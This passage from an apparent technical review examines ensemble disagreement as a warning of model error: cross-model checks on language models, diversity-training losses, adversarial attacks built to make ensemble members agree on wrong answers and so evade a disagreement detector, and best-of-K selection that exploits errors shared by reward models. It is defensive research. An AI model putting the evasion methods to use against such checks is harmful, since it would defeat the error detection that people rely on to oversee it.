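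Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. The gain was largest for the answering model's confident errors. When Qwen2.5 7B was used to evaluate answers from OLMo 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's entropy was no better than chance.

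They also compared their measures with methods that require more generated text. For pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points, the average AUROCs were:

| Method | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether both models give the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
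| Variety among ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Ordinary disagreement did at least slightly better than perplexity and entropy on all four tests, and much better on mathematics. But it can take far more computation, because the second model has to write its own answer. A right answer can have high perplexity just because its wording is unusual.

These results show that a second model can help, but they don't show that it should come from another developer. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, and sometimes much more so. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 90% of questions, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama, one of the models it checked, was right on 37%. When these two disagree, the Llama model will usually be wrong, even if their errors are correlated.

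An 8-billion-parameter Llama checked that small Llama model at least as well as the Qwen model did. The perplexity scores for the larger Llama and Qwen were, respectively, 0.82 and 0.79 on MMLU, 0.94 and 0.74 on trivia without a source text, and 0.65 each on mathematics. The larger Llama was more accurate than Qwen on trivia but much less accurate on mathematics, so greater knowledge doesn't fully explain how well it did as a checker.

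Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, differences between model families matter more than a gap in accuracy, because the size of the gap had almost no correlation with AUROC. On trivia with a source text, a larger gap was associated with better detection. They suggest that a model of similar size may lack the same facts. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally accurate on that task, and using Qwen's perplexity instead of Mistral's own entropy to detect Mistral's errors lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.42.

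### Why separately developed models err together

How a developer should address shared errors depends on their cause. If the reference answers are wrong, the developer needs a better test. If the questions are hard, more capable models or outside sources may be needed. If models share errors because one learned from another's answers, choosing a second model with a different training history could help.

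#### Difficulty and faulty labels

Kohli tests in the most detail whether difficulty explains the overlap, using the simulation, the shuffled errors and the human comparison. All three measure difficulty by human disagreement, so they can't rule out that the overlap comes from questions that only language models find hard. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions in their benchmarks. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for why similarity rises with capability, though not for the overlap as a whole.

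Kohli's analysis of items with clear human agreement is also the best evidence here that ambiguous labels don't account for most of the correlation. Manrique and colleagues inspected the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly and found that several had faults or missing information, but they didn't recalculate the overlap without those questions. Neither Kim and colleagues' regression nor Goel and colleagues' trend excludes questions with faulty reference answers, which matter most for the accurate models that both studies single out.

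#### Common data

Common training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Kim and colleagues estimated the effects of a shared developer and a shared architecture, but models that share either one can also have data, training methods and staff in common. Eisenstein and colleagues experimented with separately pretrained T5 models, but all of those models learned from samples of the same text collection, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of common data either.

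Spiro offers indirect evidence that models learn biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, people's forecasts were too high on largely the same subjects as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation is based on five subject categories and has a p-value of 0.053. Both sets of errors were also calculated from the same outcomes, so an unexpected run of events in one category would have made people and models look biased in the same direction.

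#### Imitation of other models

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly so that companies training one of their models on another's outputs wouldn't inflate the results. A model could still have been trained on a different company's outputs. Near-identical errors, like those of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, are consistent with a direct link between two models but don't show what kind of link it would be.

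A developer could isolate the effect of imitation by fine-tuning two copies of one model on the same questions, the first with answers written by people and the second with answers written by another company's model. If the two copies were equally accurate on new questions but the second shared more errors with the other company's model, that would be evidence of imitation. The test would need enough questions with carefully checked answers to measure the difference.

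## Diversity training, and inputs selected to fool every member

Coupled training usually makes ensemble members agree more, or disagree for reasons unrelated to error. But a developer can couple members on purpose, with a loss that rewards agreement on labelled data and disagreement elsewhere. Ideally, the members would disagree on exactly the inputs they get wrong. Nobody knows in advance which inputs those are, so each method uses a substitute, such as images with random noise or unlabelled data from a new source.

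### Losses that train for disagreement

#### Disagreement on noisy images

Bagnall and colleagues, whose detector for adversarial images appeared in the first section, train all the members together on the loss

$$J = J_e + \lambda J_a.$$

The first term, $J_e$, is the members' average classification loss on a clean image. The second term measures agreement on a copy $\tilde x$ of that image with small random noise. If member $n$ gives class $k$ the probability $\sigma_n^k(\tilde x)$, then $J_a$ is the average over all pairs of members of

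$$\sum_k \sigma_n^k(\tilde x)\,\sigma_m^k(\tilde x).$$

This is the chance that two members pick the same label if each draws one from its own probabilities. If both give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the chance is 0.82. If one of them reverses those probabilities, it falls to 0.18.

The loss penalizes agreement on the right label as much as agreement on a wrong one. Bagnall and colleagues accept this because they want the members to draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Their published accuracies, for all images and for the images the ensemble accepted, imply these rates for five members on CIFAR-10:

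| Images | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 2% |
| With harmless random noise | 58% | 34% |

Disagreement was more common on wrong answers in both rows, so it carried information about error. But two-thirds of the warnings on noisy images were false alarms, and on clean images the ensemble flagged only a sixth of its errors. The study didn't include an ordinary ensemble for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the agreement term contributed.

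#### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier may learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease, then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn this shortcut, because training tends to favour the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

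Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, try to push a second model away from the first one's shortcut. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model normally. It then trains the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. In a two-class task, each unlabelled input adds to the second model's loss a multiple of

$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

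where $p_j^{(y)}$ is the probability that model $j$ gives class $y$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that labels drawn from the two models differ. If both give "disease" a probability of 0.9, the term is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the term is only 0.20. When the first model relies on the drain, the second can therefore reduce its loss by looking at the lung, provided that the unlabelled X-rays include some where the drain and the disease don't occur together.

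Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a task in which colour and shape predict the training labels equally well and the first model has learned colour. If the unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training, the best second model uses shape alone.

They tested D-BAT on artificial tasks with a deliberate shortcut and on natural datasets. In two of the artificial tasks, each image joined a handwritten digit to a second picture. The digit always matched the label in training but was random in the test. The accuracies below are for the better of two models:

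| Test images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images of the test kind | D-BAT, unlabelled images of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in several visual styles, D-BAT changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

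The accuracies also limit how many errors the two models can share. In the clothing task, the first D-BAT model should be about 52.9% accurate, since it is trained in the ordinary way. The second is wrong on only 5.2% of images, so the two must disagree on at least 89% of the first model's errors and at most 10% of its right answers, where disagreement is a false alarm. For the new hospital, the same calculation gives at least 65% of errors and at most 9% of right answers. In the clothing task, two ordinary models would probably both rely on the digit and agree on most of their errors.

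D-BAT also made an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks to classify five CIFAR-10 classes and to disagree on images from the other five, then tested them on CIFAR-100. An ordinary deep ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensemble usually gave its chosen class less than 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 92% for the ordinary ensemble and 91.2% for the D-BAT ensemble.

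The method can fail if the unlabelled data are too easy to tell apart from the labelled data. Suppose the unlabelled X-rays come from a hospital that prints its name in the corner of each image. The second model could keep using the drain and reverse its answer whenever the name appears. Disagreement would then indicate only which hospital took the X-ray and would be unrelated to error. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this problem arises when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

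#### Independent answers

DivDis, the method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed at about the same time, trains several heads on a shared trunk. Each head learns from the labelled data. On unlabelled data of the new kind, the loss penalizes the mutual information between the answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of each pair of heads:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

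This is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues preferred it to directly rewarding disagreement because a head can disagree with another on every input by always outputting the opposite, while still using the same features. Another term keeps each head from giving all the unlabelled inputs the same label.

After training, people label the few inputs, usually 16, on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that does best on them. In one test, the training photographs showed every waterbird over water and every land bird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the selected DivDis head was 82.4% accurate, compared with 36.0% for the better of two ordinarily trained models, selected in the same way. On tissue from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method that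 used the same unlabelled data. On a dataset of celebrity faces, however, its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%, while one competitor reached 81.1% with settings tuned for that group.

Unlike ordinary training, this loss encourages the shared trunk to keep a second useful feature, because two heads can't make independent predictions from a single feature. It wouldn't have this effect on a frozen trunk.

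Heads can have independent errors without having independent answers, though. In a two-class task with equally common classes, two heads that are each 90% accurate with independent errors agree on 82% of inputs, because both are usually right. Heads with fully independent answers would agree on only 50%, and their error rates would then have to add up to at least 50%. The DivDis loss therefore discourages having two accurate heads that can be used to check each other. This matters little for the method's own purpose, which is to find one good head and discard the rest.

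### When forced diversity makes an ensemble worse

The three methods above train ensemble members to disagree on data other than the labelled training examples. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied losses that reward diversity on the training examples themselves. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks, using four measures of diversity. One of their objectives is $\mathcal{L}^\beta$ from the section on common losses, which is the average loss minus $\beta$ times the diversity.

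| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rewards diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Loss penalizes diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

For three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, accuracy was 71.5% with independent training, 71.1% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 70.2% at $\beta = 0.9$.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often large networks are both right and confident. If three members each give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can't become much more diverse unless at least one becomes less confident. No other member can make up for this by going above 1, so the combined prediction gets worse. Small networks make more wrong or uncertain predictions, which diversity can improve. Numerical outputs have no upper limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's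 underestimate, and large ensembles sometimes benefited from diversity on tasks with such outputs. But the lack of a limit also allows learner collusion, so the extra disagreement may still not indicate error.

Mixing different architectures adds diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues studied over 1,000 ensembles and found that mixed ones did slightly better than single-architecture ones whose members were equally good on average. Using better networks helped far more, even though those networks agreed more with one another.

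Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the diversity-trained members disagreed most. The stronger the reward for diversity, the larger that share became. This happened with both small and large networks. They remark that a method that increased disagreement only on errors would already have to be a perfect error detector.

#### The condition for a better warning

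Disagreement becomes a better warning of error only if it rises by more percentage points among wrong answers than among right ones. This can happen even when most of the new disagreement falls on right answers, because most answers are right.

Models A and B from the section on measurement make this concrete. A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and B disagrees with it on 55 of those errors and on 55 right answers. Suppose diversity training makes B disagree on another 90 inputs and leaves A unchanged:

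| New disagreements | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 6.1% | 0.74 | 5.1% |
| On 5 errors and 85 right answers | 60% | 15.6% | 0.72 | 5.0% |
| On 20 errors and 70 right answers | 75% | 13.9% | 0.81 | 3.1% |

In the last row, 70 of the 90 new warnings are false alarms, yet the ranking improves and agreement becomes more reliable. AUROC rises if the share of new disagreements that fall on errors exceeds A's own error rate of 10%. Adding disagreements at random would not achieve this, since only 5.1% of the inputs on which A and B used to agree are errors.

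D-BAT clearly passes this test in the clothing task, because its unlabelled images separate the shortcut from the feature that matters. The results of Abe and colleagues make it doubtful that a general reward for diversity would pass. To find out, a developer needs labelled inputs like those the ensemble will receive in use.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly, although a person would still see the same thing. Image tests commonly limit the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. To evade a disagreement check, an attacker has to find a change that makes the members agree on a wrong answer.

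Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, which researchers call transfer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) write in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that attacks transfer surprisingly well between models and architectures, with no comparable transfer to people.

Common features can explain this. Let $s_j(x)$ be the lead that member $j$ gives the right label over the best wrong one. A small change $\delta$ to the input alters this lead by about

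$$\nabla s_j(x)\cdot\delta = (g + a_j)\cdot\delta,$$

where $g$ is the part of the gradient that all members have in common and $a_j$ is the part specific to member $j$. A change that works against $g$ lowers every member's lead at once. Suppose three classifiers all recognize dogs mainly by the texture of their fur, and each also uses one feature of its own, such as the ears, snout or legs. Disturbing the texture can fool all three, while disturbing the ears affects only one. An attack on the members' average lead automatically favours the common part, because averaging shrinks the parts that differ.

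*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) offers some evidence for this account. It tested randomized ensembles, in which a randomly chosen member answers. A standard attack that did not account for the randomness still found images that fooled all the members, which the paper attributes to their common architecture. An ensemble of more diverse models resisted that attack, but under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of standard attacks, its accuracy was slightly below its members' average.

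#### Attacks on a detector trained for disagreement

Bagnall and colleagues tested their detector against attackers with full access to the networks. What matters for safety is how many images the ensemble gets wrong without flagging them, which also follows from their published accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Images flagged | Wrong and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% |
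| Single step, aimed at the labels | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| C&W, aimed at the labels | 68% | 30% |
| Many small steps, aimed at the labels | 49% | 50% |
| Many small steps, aimed at labels and agreement | 27% | 49% |

The detector stopped the crude single-step attack almost completely. The attack in the last row was also designed to keep the members in agreement, which nearly halved the share of images flagged. But it fooled the ensemble less often, so the share of undetected errors barely changed. Judged by detection rate alone, the last attack would look much more dangerous than the one before it.

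Another attack made larger changes to the images but was not designed to evade the detector. The ensemble classified only 9.6% of the images correctly and the detector flagged 7%, so at least 83% were misclassified and undetected. Bagnall and colleagues consider those changes very large, but the result shows that members trained to disagree on noise can still agree on a wrong label. Random noise changes thousands of pixel values in no particular direction, so it rarely resembles a change aimed at features the members share.

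#### The exchange over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside a single network by adding a small classifier to each of several layers. They did this because an attack that makes the last layer output "car" for a picture of a dog often leaves earlier layers indicating "dog". They also gave the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions, and used a voting rule called CrossMax to limit the influence of any one overconfident layer. The defence therefore relied mainly on existing differences between layers, and used no loss term to increase disagreement.

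They reported a robust accuracy (accuracy on images under attack) of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They reached these figures, which were close to or above the best then known, without adversarial training, the established but compute-intensive practice of training a network on attacked images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset:

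| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks designed for this defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the defence mostly suffered from gradient masking, which makes harmful changes hard for an attack to find but does not remove them. The randomness and the voting rule had both interfered with AutoAttack. When the researchers attacked a version that averaged the layers' outputs, many of the resulting images also fooled the original defence. This suggests that the layers still had enough in common for one small change to fool several of them.

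The first version of the critique had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, who had designed the defence, found the bug. Zhang's group corrected it and added results from a second group that had evaluated the defence separately. The table gives the corrected figures, which still show low robustness.

Zhang and colleagues say that almost all earlier defences of this kind also failed once someone designed an attack for them. The exceptions they give are adversarial training, methods that prove no small change to the input can alter the label, and randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input. An ensemble's disagreement deserves the same scepticism until someone has tried to produce unanimous errors.

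### Keeping the best of many answers

Selecting answers by their scores can also concentrate shared errors, even without an attacker. When a developer uses an ensemble of reward models to score $K$ candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average, the selection favours answers that the ensemble overrates. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

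Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the damage in August 2026. Let candidate $k$ have true quality $q_k$ and average score $R_k = q_k + \bar e_k$, leaving out any offset that is the same for all candidates. If $k^*$ is the candidate with the highest score, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{k^*} - q_{k^*}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The quantity $v$ describes how widely the ensemble's average error varies, including in its extremes. Formally, it is a number for which

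$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \bar e_k}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda.$$

If the average error is normally distributed, $v$ is its variance. In the earlier model of shared and member-specific error, this variance is $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$ for $J$ reward models.

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest error among all $K$. For any positive $\lambda$,

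$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\bar e_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the chosen answer's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the same amount, on average.

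Suppose four reward models each have an error variance of 1, half of which comes from error they all share. The variance of their average error, $v$, is then 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and with 32 candidates the bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.625 \times 3.47} = 2.08$. Adding more models with the same shared error could not lower the bound below 1.86. With four models whose errors were independent, it would be 1.32.

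The actual overrating is usually well below the bound. If the qualities and errors are all normal and the qualities also have a variance of 1, the expected values for the chosen answer are:

| Candidates | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| 32 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 0.375 |

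The last column doesn't change because the average score depends on $c + \bar u$, disagreement depends on the differences $u_j - \bar u$, and the two are independent when the errors are normal with equal variance. Searching harder therefore makes the winning answer more overrated, but the reward models' scores for it differ no more than they do for an answer picked at random. Four-fifths of the overrating comes from the shared error, which can't be detected from the scores alone. In practice disagreement may rise somewhat, as it did in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

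The bound fails if $v$ is too small to account for extreme errors, and an ordinary estimate of the variance can easily be too small. Suppose all four reward models also overrate one answer in 10,000 by 50 points. This adds only 0.25 to the variance, and using the new variance as $v$ gives a bound of 4.1 for 12,500 candidates. But the candidates have a 71% chance of including at least one such answer, so the expected overrating is above 35. Afrin and Shihab therefore state the condition on extremes as an assumption. They extend the bound to searches that learn from earlier scores only if the condition still holds at every step, and they don't claim it covers reinforcement learning in which the language model keeps changing.

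#### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested real ensembles on grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the answers exactly. They used five reward models from three families, formed all 31 possible ensembles from them, and had each choose among up to 32 answers from a language model with 360 million parameters. With all five reward models and 32 candidates, the results on 120 test problems were:

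| How the answer was chosen | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Average score | 10.0% |
| Average score with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

Combining the reward models helped a little. The average of all five chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points, and it overrated its choices less. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The apparent gain from penalizing disagreement was one more right answer in 120 problems.

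This was a weak test of whether disagreement is useful. Only 3% of the language model's answers were right, so most problems had no right answer to choose, and even a perfect rule could have picked a right answer for only 44 problems. The audit also covered only one task and one small language model, so it could have missed a useful effect of disagreement.

An earlier run by Afrin and Shihab used a held-out reward model as the judge. With 32 candidates from the same language model, using four reward models from three families instead of one reduced overrating from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardized scale. The shortfall in quality compared with the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four were worth about 1.6 independent reward models. The two ensembles differed in both the number of reward models and which ones they contained, so the run can't isolate the effect of adding members,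 and the judge may have shared some of their errors.
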